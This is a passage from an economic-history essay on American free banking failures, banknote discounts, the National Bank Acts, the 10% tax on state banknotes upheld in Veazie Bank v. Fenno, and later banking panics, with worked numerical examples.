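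Two banks show how much the choice of bonds mattered. At the end of 1860 the Bank of America in Mount Carmel held only Illinois bonds, and its notes eventually paid 93 cents on the dollar. The Bank of Commonwealth in Robinson held only Missouri bonds, and its notes paid 53 cents.

Economopoulos also looked for signs of wildcat banking among the 89 failures. He checked whether each bank had closed within a year, operated in a place with fewer than 200 people, or bought bonds when it could get notes worth more than the bonds. He found none of these signs at 52 banks, one at 28 and two at eight. Only the Farmers' Bank in New Canton had all three. None of the failed banks opened between April and July 1861, when the loophole would have been most profitable.

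The historian Dan Du, whom the Cato Institute cites, still calls the Illinois banks wildcats because they had never been ready to pay coin on demand and many had no office anyone could find. The label seems fair for many of them, but it does not show that they deceived anyone. Most banks outside Chicago had stopped paying coin by May 1858, and people in Illinois kept using their notes for more than two years afterward.

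Wisconsin got through the same shock with fewer losses. Its banks jointly stopped redeeming notes in coin, and the state did not close them for doing so. A similar suspension had protected Michigan's wildcat banks in 1837, but Wisconsin's banks were already established and had deposited marketable bonds. Dwyer reports that 47% of Wisconsin's banks closed, compared with 87% in Illinois. He credits the suspension with much of this difference and with cutting noteholders' losses by about 20 percentage points.

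### Why some banks survived

Falling bond prices cannot fully explain which banks failed, since banks with similar bonds often fared differently. Economopoulos (1990), in *Free Bank Failures in New York and Wisconsin*, notes that southern bonds made up a little over 70% of the bond holdings of Wisconsin banks that closed in 1860 and 1861, compared with 64% for those that stayed open.

He matched 44 Wisconsin banks that closed with similar banks that survived, and did the same for 52 banks in New York. In both states the survivors generally had more loans and coin, fewer bonds, more deposits and fewer notes. Most of the New York reports he used came before a price fall, so the differences there suggest that the survivors had been better prepared. The Wisconsin evidence is weaker because all the reports came after prices had started to fall. By then, depositors who knew a bank was in trouble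 might already have withdrawn their money, making its balance sheet look worse.

*Bank failures in banking panics*, a Federal Reserve working paper, adds that how risky a bank's assets were before a panic helps predict whether the bank failed and how much its noteholders lost. Jaremski reached a similar conclusion from data covering far more banks. He blames the bond-secured notes for the underlying problem but finds that a bank could have avoided failure by making more loans and issuing fewer notes. His dissertation, *Free banking* (2010), describes the system as "flawed by construction," though many bankers and noteholders found ways to adjust to the risk.

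Bankers were partly responsible for the failures, but some states also discouraged them from lending. Illinois required free banks to back their notes with bonds and made it less profitable for them to hold much else. Dwyer explains that the state limited the interest free banks could charge on loans but not the interest private bankers could charge, so owners had a reason to lend through a separate private bank and use the free bank mainly to issue notes against bonds. In later work on Illinois, Economopoulos found that a tax change in 1853 also led free banks to make fewer loans.

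A state could also avoid the problem, as New York did. Most of its losses came in the early years, when it still accepted other states' bonds. It later limited banks to its own bonds, federal bonds and some mortgages, and it had no bank runs in 1860 or 1861. New York was fortunate that its credit stayed good, because its banks would have been badly exposed if the state had defaulted.

### How people priced a stranger's notes

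Banknote reporters printed the discount at which dealers in the publisher's city would buy a distant bank's notes, so a merchant did not need to inspect the bank's bonds. In June 1860 these discounts were small even for western banks. In the prices that Dwyer collected, most Illinois notes sold at a discount of 2.25% and most Wisconsin notes at 2.75%. By June 1861 every Illinois bank's notes sold at a discount of at least 60%, and every Wisconsin bank's at 20% or more.

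The discounts also helped to test new banks. In *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Debt Markets*, Gorton studied banks that first issued notes between 1838 and 1860. Dealers discounted their notes more than those of otherwise similar banks with a record of paying, and the extra discount shrank as the new banks showed that they could redeem their notes.

Suppose it costs $2 to send $100 of notes from Philadelphia to the town where they were issued and bring back the coin. In Philadelphia, notes from an established bank in that town sell for about $98, while notes from a new bank in the same town sell for $95. A dealer who buys the new bank's notes and redeems them makes $3 if the bank pays. The new bank therefore faces demands for coin before it has put many notes into circulation. If it keeps paying, the price of its notes rises toward $98 and the dealer's profit disappears. Gorton found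 that dealers judged new banks more accurately as the telegraph and railroads spread.

He concluded that this was why wildcat banks had not overwhelmed the currency. The finding especially helps defenders of private notes because it comes from an economist who now argues against private money. It also fits his later argument, since the market kept new banks honest only because dealers worked to find out which notes were good.

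City prices may tell us little about most people's experience, however. *The Extent of the Market for Early American Bank Notes* (Bodenhorn 2023) uses banks' records of the notes they held and a small note broker's books to trace how far notes traveled. Most stayed within about 50 miles of the bank that issued them, and few went as far as 200 miles, so most people probably handled notes from banks they could have heard about locally. This reduces the cost of distance discounts, but it also makes a banknote reporter published in Philadelphia weak evidence of how well a farmer in Indiana could judge a note.

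State bans on bank branches also partly caused the distance discounts. A bank with only one office could redeem a note only there, so a note that had traveled 200 miles had to go 200 miles back. If the bank had been able to open a branch 20 miles from the holder, the holder could have redeemed the note there instead. Selgin argues in another Cato Institute essay that the bans did more to cause discounts than the lack of federal oversight did.

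### States that banned banks

Arkansas and Iowa both tried to avoid bad notes by banning banks in the 1840s. If Bray Hammond was right that people without banks were better off than people in Michigan, Wisconsin, Indiana and Illinois, these bans should have looked like a success.

Rockoff's figures suggest that a ban left many people looking for a substitute. In 1859 a bankers' directory listed 100 private bankers in Iowa, more than in any state except New York, Ohio and Illinois. They had no charter or limited liability, and they could take deposits and make loans but not issue notes. Arkansas had about ten chartered banks for every 100,000 people in 1840 but none in 1850 or 1860, and the directory listed only two private bankers there in 1860. The directory was incomplete, but the state clearly had very little banking of any kind.

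A state that banned banks also could not easily keep out other states' notes. Minnesota's auditor reported in 1861 that two banks chartered there had no office in the state and that their notes circulated entirely in Wisconsin. A state without banks probably still had to deal with notes like these, and it had no power to inspect the issuing banks or hold their bonds.

Iowa ended its ban in 1857 and passed a free banking law the next year. Michigan passed a second free banking law in 1857, with much stricter rules about security, and Rockoff finds no sign of wildcat banking under it. Legislators in both states, having lived with opposite extremes, evidently thought regulated banks were worth having, which counts against Hammond's view. Their choices do not show that state banks were better than a national system, because neither state had that option.

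### What the averages leave out

Defenders of the traditional account can accept most of these figures and still object to pooling the states, because the safety of notes in New York mattered little to a merchant in the Midwest. New York had 449 of the 709 banks in Rolnick and Weber's study and was by far the safest of the four states. Without it, 70 of the 233 banks with redemption records failed, or 30%. Adding Illinois raises this to 161 of 373, or 43%.

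The loss estimates also leave out some of the losses of people who had to sell their notes during a panic. In June 1861 a person who needed cash in New York City could get at most 40 cents for a dollar of Illinois notes, while holders who could wait recovered about 67 cents on average from the failed banks. Waiting was easier for a merchant with savings than for a laborer who had to buy food that week. A Chicago newspaper quoted by Economopoulos warned that "the day laborers will never be content to work for 'wildcat'" notes worth less than a third of their face value.

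People with better information could also pass their losses to others. Dwyer mentions that Wisconsin's banks decided in 1861 to stop accepting ten banks' notes at par, but announced the decision only after some businesses had paid their workers with those notes. The workers rioted. A study that counts only final payments would record no loss for a worker who sold a note at a steep discount if the issuing bank later paid in full.

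The shrinking supply of notes also hurt everyone who still needed money for daily business. The amount in circulation fell by about 45% in Indiana between October 1854 and January 1856, and by 60% in Wisconsin and 84% in Illinois between January 1860 and January 1862.

Everyone who accepted notes also had to check them, even in years when no bank failed. Selgin, in a reply published by the Cato Institute, says that Gorton and his coauthors treat discounts as proof that competing banks can never supply first-rate money. He objects that they ignore both the bans on branches and the clearinghouses through which banks returned one another's notes. Selgin answers the argument about discounts well, but a shopkeeper would still have had to decide whether an unfamiliar note was genuine.

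Rockoff tried to measure some of this cost by comparing how much bank money people held in different states in 1860. After allowing for wealth and the size of the urban population, he found that people in states with a history of wildcat banking each held about $6.55 less. He estimated from this that wildcat banking had reduced their income by about $1 per person a year, using assumptions that tended to overstate the loss.

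But this comparison covers only states that used private notes, so it cannot show what people would have gained from a uniform currency. Rockoff also cites an estimate by the economic historian Stanley Engerman that losing the Second Bank cost the country about 0.15% of national income a year. Engerman based the estimate on the extra coin that people and banks held afterward, so it leaves out the time shopkeepers spent checking notes and the sales they lost by refusing them.

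## What the National Bank Acts required and how a tax made them bind

Illinois noteholders lost money in 1861 because their state let banks secure notes with southern bonds. Even in good years, notes from distant banks traded below face value because each bank redeemed its notes only at its own office. Congress changed both rules but kept most of the free banking system, including the bond deposit and the published reports. In a study of American banking after 1863, Sylla (1969) describes the federal laws as modeled on state free banking laws, especially New York's law of 1838.

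The OCC acknowledges that Congress passed the first version, in February 1863, with little review or debate. Hugh McCulloch, the first Comptroller, rewrote much of it, and the U.S. Congress' *National Currency Act* of June 3, 1864 took its place. The version that the U.S. Congress had passed in 1863 asked for less capital but larger reserves:

| Rule | 1863 | 1864 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | $50,000, or $100,000 in cities of more than 10,000 people | $100,000, or $200,000 in cities of more than 50,000; $50,000 in places of up to 6,000 if the Treasury secretary approved |
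| Capital paid in before opening | 30% | 50% |
| Minimum deposit of US bonds | One-third of paid-in capital | One-third of paid-in capital, and at least $30,000 |
| Limit on notes | 90% of the bonds' market value, but no more than their face value | 90% of the bonds' market value or face value, whichever was lower |
| Reserve against notes and deposits | 25% | 25% in 17 named cities, 15% elsewhere |

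The 1864 Act doubled the minimum capital for a bank in a town of 8,000 people to $100,000 but cut its required reserve from 25% to 15% of notes and deposits.

### Who could get a charter

Any five people could apply for a charter. They had to name the town, the shareholders and the amount of capital, and pay in any unpaid capital within about five months of opening. Each director had to own at least ten shares, with a total face value of $1,000, and swear that he had not pledged them for a loan. The bank could not lend against its own shares. These rules made it harder for a bank to count capital its owners had never put in, as some state banks did with the "loans to stockholders" on their balance sheets.

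The Comptroller then checked whether the founders had met the conditions. If they had, he had to let the bank open, much as a state official did under free banking. But he could withhold permission if he had reason to think they wanted the bank for purposes other than the Act's "legitimate objects", a phrase Congress did not define. Free banking laws had given officials no such discretion. The OCC reports that McCulloch evaluated applications himself and favored existing state banks over new ones because he thought the system needed experienced managers.

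Congress gave the Comptroller some protection from bankers and politicians. He served a five-year term under the Treasury secretary and could have no financial interest in a national bank. Under the 1863 law, the president needed the Senate's consent to remove him early, but from 1864 the president only had to give the Senate his reasons.

### Bonds, notes and reserves

A new bank sent its bonds to the Treasury and received blank notes, which became money once the bank's officers signed them. The bank could issue notes worth up to 90 percent of the bonds' market value or face value, whichever was lower. If bonds with a face value of $100,000 had a market value of $80,000, the bank could issue $72,000 of notes. If their market value was $110,000, it could issue $90,000, whereas the 1863 rule would have allowed $99,000. A bank's notes could never exceed its paid-in capital, and Congress capped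 the notes of all national banks together at $300 million.

A similar valuation rule may have led some state banks to choose risky bonds, but national banks could not, because the Treasury accepted only federal bonds. If the bonds' market value later fell below the amount of a bank's notes, the Comptroller could demand the difference in money or more bonds. A bank with $90,000 of notes would therefore face no demand as its bonds fell from $100,000 to $90,000, even though that fall would erase its margin of safety.

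The bank also had to keep a reserve of lawful money. This included coin and greenbacks, the paper notes that the Treasury had issued since 1862 without promising to pay coin for them on demand. The law did not require gold, although Federal Reserve History describes the reserve in New York City as gold. A bank that fell short could not make most kinds of new loans or pay dividends until it rebuilt its reserve. If it was still short 30 days after a warning, the Comptroller could close it if the Treasury secretary agreed.

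Much of the reserve did not have to be in the bank's own vault. A country bank could keep three-fifths of it on deposit with national banks in the 17 cities, and a bank in one of the other 16 cities could keep half of its own reserve in New York. Suppose a country bank owes $100,000 in notes and deposits and every bank keeps as little cash as the law allows:

| Where the money is | Required reserve | Cash in the vault |
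|---|---|---|
| Country bank, owing $100,000 | $15,000 | $6,000 |
| Chicago bank, owing the country bank $9,000 | $2,250 | $1,125 |
| New York bank, owing the Chicago bank $1,125 | $281 | $281 |

The country bank reports a 15% reserve, but the three vaults together hold only about $7,400 in cash against its $100,000 of debts. Holding less cash made banks more profitable, and it also linked them in later panics.

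### How a note could keep its full value

A national bank had to redeem its notes at par at its own counter. It also had to appoint another national bank to redeem them in a large city. Country banks could choose a bank in any of 17 cities, while banks in those cities had to choose one in New York. Every national bank had to accept other national banks' notes at par from people who owed it money, and the federal government accepted them at par for all payments owed to it except import duties.

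Suppose a merchant in Cincinnati receives a $10 note from a national bank in a small Iowa town. Before the war, a dealer might have bought a $10 Iowa note for $9.75. Now the merchant can use the note to pay $10 of federal tax or repay $10 of a loan from his own national bank, even if nobody there has heard of the Iowa bank. He can also redeem it through the Iowa bank's agent in Chicago. A shopkeeper can still legally refuse the note, but she has much less reason to, since so many people around her owe money to a national bank or the government.

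None of these arrangements guaranteed that a noteholder could get coin. The banks had stopped paying out coin at the end of 1861, and a national bank could redeem its notes in greenbacks. The Act made national notes worth the same as each other and as greenbacks, a weaker guarantee than the payment in coin promised on prewar banknotes.

### Reports and examiners

National banks had to report their assets and debts under oath every quarter and publish the report in a local newspaper. They also sent the Comptroller a shorter statement each month. A bank that sent its quarterly report more than five days late owed $100 for each further day.

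The law fixed the dates of the quarterly reports in advance, so a dishonest banker could have borrowed cash for the day, as some bankers in Michigan had done when they expected a commissioner. Examiners were the main protection against this. The Comptroller could send one as often as he thought necessary, and the examiner could question the bank's staff under oath. A bank employee who made a false entry to deceive an examiner faced at least five years in prison. But Congress set no minimum number of visits. Michigan's law had required one every three months.

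The bank paid the examiner $5 a day, plus $2 for every 25 miles of travel. It could not choose him or negotiate his fee, which reduced the risk that he would be lenient because the bank was paying him. Apart from the courts, no other authority could inspect a national bank, so state officials had no right to see its books.

Congress also restricted what banks could do with their money. A bank could not lend more than a tenth of its capital to one borrower, with exceptions for some commercial bills, and it could take a mortgage only to secure an existing debt. A bank could lose its charter if its directors knowingly broke the law, but the Comptroller first had to prove the violation in federal court.

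### What happened when a bank failed

A hypothetical country bank with $100,000 of capital owes $90,000 on its notes and $60,000 to depositors. It has deposited $100,000 of bonds with the Treasury. Many of its borrowers have stopped paying, and its loans and cash are together worth $52,000.

If the cashier refuses to pay a noteholder, the noteholder has a notary record the refusal. The notary informs the Comptroller, who can send an agent to confirm it. The bank has ten days after hearing of the agent's appointment to ask a federal court to stop the process. Otherwise the Comptroller declares the bonds forfeited and tells noteholders to bring their notes to the Treasury, which pays them $90,000 in lawful money without waiting for the bonds to be sold.

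When the Comptroller auctions the bonds in New York, they fetch only $80,000. The Treasury has now paid out $10,000 more than it has received. To recover this, the Act gives it "a first and paramount lien upon all the assets" of the bank, ahead of every claim except the costs of winding up the business. A receiver collects the bank's remaining money and pays it out in this order:

| Claim | Amount owed | Amount paid from the $52,000 |
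|---|---|---|
| Costs of the receivership | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Treasury, for the gap on the bonds | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Depositors | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Shareholders | Whatever remains | $0 |

The depositors bear the gap at first. They get 67 cents on the dollar. If the bonds had fetched $90,000, the depositors would have shared $50,000, or 83 cents on the dollar.

The receiver can then call on the shareholders. Under double liability, each shareholder can lose the money invested in the shares and also owe up to the shares' face value. To cover the missing $20,000, the receiver has to charge the shareholders 20% of the bank's $100,000 of capital, so a person with ten shares owes $200. No shareholder has to pay another's portion, so if the owners of half the shares have no money, the depositors receive only another $10,000. The Treasury loses money only if the receiver collects less than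 $12,000 from the bank's assets and its shareholders combined.

Under most free banking laws, noteholders would have depended on the bond sale, which in this case would have paid them about 89 cents on the dollar. The federal system moved that risk to depositors and shareholders. Congress also barred a failing bank from paying favored creditors first, although the bank could still redeem its notes. The Bank of Brest in Michigan had tried to keep control of its assets by signing them over to a trustee it chose.

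The Comptroller could have demanded $10,000 from this bank when its bonds fell to $80,000, but a bank close to failing might not have had the money. A fall that large would also have affected every national bank, since they all held federal bonds. The Treasury could still have paid noteholders in greenbacks if Congress authorized enough of them. Noteholders would then have received all the dollars they were owed, though each dollar might have bought less.

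### Why bankers were slow to join

A state bank could become a national bank if the owners of two-thirds of its stock agreed, but neither the 1863 nor the 1864 law required it to. It could keep its state charter and go on issuing its own notes. By the end of 1864, almost two years after Lincoln signed the first law, only 683 banks had national charters, according to Federal Reserve History.

McCulloch understood the bankers' reluctance because, before he became Comptroller, he had lobbied against the bill in Washington as president of the state-owned Bank of Indiana. The OCC lists several reasons other bankers hesitated, including the capital requirements, stricter oversight and the ban on real estate lending. Some also disliked giving up names like the Planters and Drovers Bank to become the "First National" or "Second National" bank of their town. The 1864 law gave national banks six months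 to choose another name with the Comptroller's approval.

The national charter also offered many bankers little extra profit. Suppose a country bank has $100,000 of its own money, can lend at 7%, and pays a 1% yearly tax on its notes under either charter. As a national bank, it buys $100,000 of federal bonds paying 6%, deposits them, and receives $90,000 of notes. It keeps 15% of the $90,000 in reserve and lends the other $76,500. As a state bank that doesn't have to deposit bonds, it lends its own $100,000 and also issues $90,000 of notes with the same 15% reserve.

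| Yearly income | National bank | State bank |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on its own $100,000 | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| Interest on $76,500 of loans made with notes | $5,355 | $5,355 |
| Tax on notes | –$900 | –$900 |
| Total | $10,455 | $11,455 |

In this example, the state charter is worth $1,000 a year more than a national one. Customers might have preferred the safer national notes, but they had been using the state bank's notes for years. A free bank had less to lose by switching, since it already had to buy bonds.

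### How far the system was a way to sell war bonds

The federal government went from a $5.6 million surplus before the war to a $423 million deficit by 1862, according to Federal Reserve History. Congress authorized $750 million of bonds in 1861 and 1862, but the OCC notes that sales faltered as the Union lost battles. A law requiring banks to buy bonds would help sell them.

A national bank had to deposit federal bonds with the Treasury equal to a third of its paid-in capital, even if it issued no notes. Because a bank without notes had no noteholders for the bonds to protect, this rule is hard to explain except as a way to support federal borrowing.

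Other rules show that Congress also cared about the currency. Requiring banks to redeem their notes at par and accept one another's notes did not directly increase bond sales. The $300 million cap on notes limited demand for bonds, because banks needed only about $333 million of them at par to issue that amount. Senator Sherman told his colleagues that the purpose was a uniform currency, and Chase called this the central idea of the plan. Both men had reason to prefer that description to one about borrowing money, but the text of the law partly supports it.

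The plan's supporters had promised that it would raise tens of millions of dollars a year for the war, but the OCC says it brought in a fraction of that during the war. Banks made their large bond purchases later. *National banking under the Federal Reserve System* lists 1,582 national banks at the end of 1865, with total capital of $403.3 million and an even larger sum in government bonds. Their notes came to about half of their capital, or roughly $200 million, and had to be backed by about $224 million of bonds at par. The banks therefore held at least $179 million more in bonds than their notes required. Some of this excess probably secured government deposits, for which the Treasury also required bonds, and banks may have bought some as an investment.

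By then the fighting had been over for months. The bond rule created a lasting group of buyers for the war debt, but it financed little of the war.

### A tax that ended state banknotes

Congress only later tried to tax state notes out of existence. The first act put a 2% yearly tax on national notes, as the account in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869) makes clear, though Federal Reserve History says the tax fell on state notes. A week later Congress set the same rates for both kinds of notes, 1% up to a certain proportion of a bank's capital and 2% above it. The Court thought Congress was at first inclined to favor state banks. In June 1864 Congress began collecting the tax on state notes monthly, with monthly reports from which officials learned how many of the notes were in circulation.

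In March 1865 Congress took a much harsher approach by taxing any bank, state or national, 10% of the face value of the state bank notes it paid out after July 1, 1866. In July 1866 Congress moved the date to August 1 and extended the tax to notes issued by private individuals.

The 10% tax applied each time a bank paid out a state bank note, not once a year. If a state bank lent $1,000 in its own notes for three months at 7%, it earned $17.50 and owed $100 in tax, and it owed another $100 each time it lent the notes again. A national bank that paid out the same notes would owe the tax too, so it had reason to refuse them or return them to the issuer. State notes were still legal to hold and spend, but no bank could profitably pay them out.

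Federal Reserve History gives these totals for state notes in circulation:

| Year | State bank notes |
|---|---|
| 1863 | $239 million |
| 1864 | $179 million |
| 1865 | $143 million |
| 1867 | $4 million |

The tax cannot explain the whole decline. State notes had already fallen by $96 million between 1863 and 1865, partly because banks that took national charters replaced their old notes. But the remaining $143 million fell to $4 million by 1867. Many bankers took national charters before any tax was due, more than doubling the number of national banks during 1865.

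Jaremski (2013), in *State Banks and the National Banking Acts*, uses a bank-by-bank census to separate the effects of the different rules. He counts 934 state banks that converted to national charters between 1863 and 1870 and 263 that closed. He attributes the many closures to the tax and finds that the capital requirements had kept many banks from converting. Therefore, although the national charter was legally optional, a small bank that depended on its notes could not afford either to convert or to remain a state bank. A bank that relied mainly on deposits could keep its state charter because the 10% tax did not apply to deposits.

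### The challenge from Maine

The Veazie Bank had held a charter from Maine since 1848, with the right to issue notes. When it refused to pay the 10% tax, a federal collector named Fenno prepared to seize its property. The bank paid under protest and sued him to get its money back.

Its lawyers argued that this was a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. A state with a tenth of the people would then have had to pay a tenth of the tax, even if its banks issued hardly any notes. They also argued that Congress could not destroy a right that Maine had granted.

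Chief Justice Salmon P. Chase, who had helped create the national banks as Treasury secretary, wrote the majority opinion. He reviewed every direct tax since 1798 and concluded that the term covered taxes on people and land, but not a tax on banknotes. He also reasoned that the tax fell on contracts the bank had made under its Maine charter, not on the charter itself, and that Congress could tax those contracts just as it could tax the tickets of a state-chartered railroad.

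The bank also complained that Congress had set the rate high enough to destroy its business. Chase answered that courts could not strike down a tax for being too heavy, because voters should hold Congress responsible for that. He added that since Congress had the power to provide a national currency, it could restrain the circulation of notes "not issued under its own authority."

Justice Nelson dissented, joined by Justice Davis. He pointed out that states had chartered banks since before the Constitution, and that Congress had left those banks alone for more than 75 years. He thought it made no sense to tax banknotes as a bank's property, because they were debts the bank owed. In his view, the tax instead fell on the states' power to create banks and could "annihilate" it. He put the total burden on state banks at about 16% a year, but he reached this figure by adding percentages of different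 things, including notes, dividends and deposits.

Nelson was more candid about the tax's purpose than the majority was in its railroad comparison, since Congress meant to drive state bank notes out of use but had no such aim for railroad tickets. The majority's argument about currency is stronger because there the majority admitted this purpose and defended it. The U.S. Supreme Court later relied on *Veazie* to uphold a 10% tax on banks that paid out notes issued by towns and cities, over the bank's objection that the tax fell on an instrument of the state of Arkansas.

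### A permit or a share of public power

Chase's opinion treated national bank notes as the government's money. He wrote that the government furnished them and was responsible for redeeming them if the bank did not. On this view, a national charter differed from an ordinary license because Congress was giving private shareholders and managers part of its job of supplying money.

The debates of the 1860s support this reading. Several members of Congress asked why the Treasury should not issue more greenbacks and leave the banks out. Chase, then Treasury secretary, answered that a government that could print money without limit would be tempted to print too much. In peacetime it might also have to make loans to put money into circulation, which would turn the Treasury into a bank and expose it to political favoritism. Private owners with their own money at risk were meant to guard against both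 dangers. Representative Samuel Hooper, who drafted much of the law, compared the plan to dividing the old Bank of the United States into many parts.

Several of the rules also make more sense on this reading. The government printed the notes, guaranteed them and accepted them for taxes, which it would not usually do for a private product it was only permitting. Chase defended the tax on national notes as the public's share of the profit from creating money. National banks could also serve as the government's depositories and financial agents.

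A national bank's charter is best understood as a delegation of public power over notes, attached to an ordinary banking business. Delegation describes that ordinary business less well. National banks were entirely privately owned, and their owners chose the borrowers and kept the profits. Taking deposits and making loans needed no federal permission, and state banks still did both. The Comptroller also had to charter founders who met the conditions and had a legitimate purpose, which looks more like licensing than choosing a contractor.

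The argument about currency in *Veazie* would not help Congress tax out of existence a private product that it had not undertaken to supply itself, such as an unlicensed AI model. The argument that courts cannot judge a tax excessive would apply much more broadly, because it did not depend on the notes being money.

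## What improved after 1866 and what did not

By 1867 the tax had driven out almost all state bank notes, leaving national bank notes and greenbacks as the country's paper money. Congress meant people to treat the two as equal, but for several years banks did not always do so, because the law had a gap.

A national bank had to take other national banks' notes at par from people who owed it money, but it did not have to take them as deposits. It often had reason to refuse them, because it had to hold lawful money in reserve against deposits, and other banks' notes did not count toward that reserve. Weber (2015), in *The Efficiency of Private E-Money-Like Systems*, cites James Buell, a New York bank president who testified in February 1874 that the city's banks refused national bank notes when they had too many. A bank that did accept other banks' notes could pay them out to its own customers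 or return them to the issuer at its own expense.

Congress closed the gap in June 1874 by creating a clearing agency at the Treasury. Every national bank had to keep greenbacks there equal to 5% of its notes, and could count them toward its reserve. Any bank could then send in other banks' notes, unsorted, in multiples of $1,000, and receive greenbacks. The Treasury sorted the notes and required each issuer to replace the greenbacks paid out for them.

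A bank with $90,000 of notes therefore kept $4,500 at the Treasury. If $10,000 of its notes came in during a month, it had to supply $10,000 in greenbacks and pay its share of the transport and sorting. The bank that sent the notes in paid none of the agency's costs. Weber thinks this was essential, because banks that had to pay to clear other banks' notes would have kept refusing or discounting them. According to Weber, historians generally agree that national notes passed at par with one another and with greenbacks after 1874.

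Greenbacks were worth less than gold until January 1, 1879, when the Treasury began redeeming them in coin. National notes were therefore uniform for about five years before anyone could count on exchanging them for the coin Lincoln had promised.

Counterfeiting also seems to have become a small problem. A Boston cashier estimated in 1873 that people had presented no more than $250 in counterfeits of other banks' notes at his bank in the past year. Small purchases remained awkward, however, because national banks could not issue notes below $5 after 1879. Weber estimates that $5 in 1864 was worth about $75 in 2015.

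### What noteholders lost when a bank failed

Weber counts 513 failures among the 10,472 national banks that had opened by the start of 1914. The Treasury paid the noteholders in full every time and recovered all its own money.

This record is weak evidence of how well the banks were run, since noteholders were safe mainly because the Treasury had promised to pay them regardless of what a bank's assets were worth. In most years national banks failed at about the same rate as state banks had before 1861, but their worst years were milder. The national rate peaked at 1.7% in 1893, while more than 4% of state banks had failed in some years between 1818 and 1821 and between 1838 and 1842.

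The Treasury could keep that promise cheaply because federal bonds sold above par for most of the period. One issue dipped below par in late 1878 and early 1879, but none collapsed as southern bonds had in 1861. Receivers also collected money from shareholders in well over half of the failures.

### Whether safer notes helped trade

The United States had 1,600 private currencies before the Civil War, by Xu's count. In *Real effects of supplying safe private money*, Xu and Yang (2024) tried to measure the value of safer money by studying 147 towns that had fewer than 6,000 people in 1870, no national bank by 1875, and between 4,000 and 8,000 people in 1880.

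A new national bank needed twice as much capital in a town just above 6,000 people as in one just below, so similar towns on either side of the line had very different chances of getting a bank. The study compared these towns because bankers prefer towns that are about to grow, which would distort a simple comparison of towns with and without banks.

For each town they calculated "monetary market access," a measure of how easily its people could trade with every other place:

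access = sum over all other places of N ÷ (μ × φ⁴)

N is the other place's population and φ is the cost of moving goods there. The cost of making payments, μ, is 1 if both places have a national bank and more than 1 otherwise. For example, a city of 10,000 people with φ = 1.1 and μ = 1.05 adds about 6,500 to the town's access. If the town gains a national bank and μ falls to 1, the city adds about 6,830, or 5% more.

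Towns below the population line gained 62% more access to banking by 1885. Xu and Yang estimate that an increase in access of one standard deviation, a typical difference between towns, raised farm and factory output per adult man by 15.1% between 1880 and 1890. When they used only changes in banking outside a town's own county, which a new local bank could not have caused, the estimate was 6.2%.

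The smaller figure is probably the better guide. A new bank brings loans as well as notes, and *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) used the same capital rule to show that easier entry led banks to lend more. Xu and Yang control for the volume of lending but acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out its influence. But they find that manufacturers bought more materials without investing much more in equipment, as one would expect if easier payment had helped.

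The study also does not compare national notes with the state notes of 1860. It begins after state notes had disappeared, so all 147 towns were already under the federal system and differed in how close they were to a bank that had to honor its notes at par. The researchers did not observe the discounts people paid. They assumed that using money outside the network cost more where transport cost more.

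This conflicts with Weber. If national notes passed at par everywhere after 1874, a town should have lost little by not having a national bank. Xu and Yang reply that state banks did not have to take the notes at par, and that some lent in national notes but demanded repayment in greenbacks or coin. Their results support the idea that people gain from money they can use everywhere, but don't show how much the country gained by abolishing state notes.

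### Whether state notes would have improved anyway

In *The Suppression of State Banknotes*, Selgin (2000) thinks the public might have been better off in the long run if state banks had kept the right to issue notes. He argues that the 10% tax neither improved the currency nor helped to sell war bonds. In his view, Congress removed a competing kind of money to offset the inflation that greenbacks and national notes were causing.

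Discounts on banknotes had fallen a long way by 1860. In 1842, after Illinois banks had committed more than $5 million to a canal, dealers in Philadelphia discounted the state's notes by about 70% on average. By June 1860 the usual discount on Illinois notes was 2.25%. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) calculates that someone who bought $154.6 million of Northern banknotes at par and sold them all in New York would have lost $1.5 million, or just under 1%, even if every doubtful note was worthless. That is a smaller percentage than a shop now pays to process a credit card payment.

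Private notes could also circulate without discounts. In New England they generally passed at par before the war because the Suffolk Bank in Boston cleared them. According to a Cato Institute essay, a couple of dozen commercial banks in Canada issued notes after 1867 that were payable in coin and backed by the banks' general assets, with no deposit of government bonds. Canada lends some support to Selgin's argument, though shopkeepers there had only those few issuers to keep track of.

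The calculation of a 1% loss uses note prices from one moment, but such prices could change quickly, as those of Illinois notes did in 1861. It also leaves out the work of checking notes.

The national banks' own early years are the best evidence against Selgin's view. Their notes carried a federal guarantee, looked alike, and could be used to pay taxes and repay bank loans. New York banks still refused them in 1874, and Congress had to create the clearing agency to stop this. It seems unlikely that the notes of more than a thousand state banks, with no common guarantee, would have reached par nationwide on their own. Weber doubts that the United States would have had a uniform currency without the tax.

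But this reply supports clearing and a guarantee more strongly than it supports the tax. Congress could have offered both to any state bank that deposited good bonds, but never did. Selgin argues persuasively that state notes had become fairly cheap to use in quiet years. He has less evidence that they would have become uniform, or safe in a year like 1861.

### Five panics in 35 years

None of this stopped banking panics. Paddrik, Park and Wang (2016), in *Bank Networks and Systemic Risk*, list five major ones under the national system:

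| Year | Where the trouble began | Did New York banks suspend cash payments? |
|---|---|---|
| 1873 | Failure of Jay Cooke & Co. | Yes |
| 1884 | Failure of Grant and Ward | No |
| 1890 | Failure of Decker, Howell & Co. | No |
| 1893 | Withdrawals by country banks | Yes |
| 1907 | Failure of the Knickerbocker Trust Company | Yes |

Jay Cooke's firm was a private bank, Grant & Ward and Decker, Howell & Co. were brokerages, and the Knickerbocker was a trust company with a state charter. The Comptroller could not send an examiner into any of them.

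In a suspension, banks stayed open and cleared checks but stopped paying out cash freely. The New York Herald of September 23, 1873, reproduced in *Park Bank (New York, NY)*, reported that only one city bank had refused to pay out greenbacks the previous afternoon, offering certified checks instead. The paper described the mood among bankers as "surprisingly good." The city's banks suspended soon afterward.

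During the three suspensions, cash sold for more than its face value in checks. At a premium of 3%, for example, an employer who needed $1,000 in cash for wages had to write a currency dealer a check for $1,030. Checks on local banks were thus discounted by about the same percentage as a New York dealer might have taken off an Indiana banknote before the war.

This did damage even though few national banks closed. The Comptroller of the Currency reported 34 failures and suspensions of national banks in the year that included the panic of 1907. Ten of those banks, with almost two-thirds of the total liabilities, later reopened. Most of the harm fell on businesses that could not meet their payrolls and depositors who could not withdraw their money.

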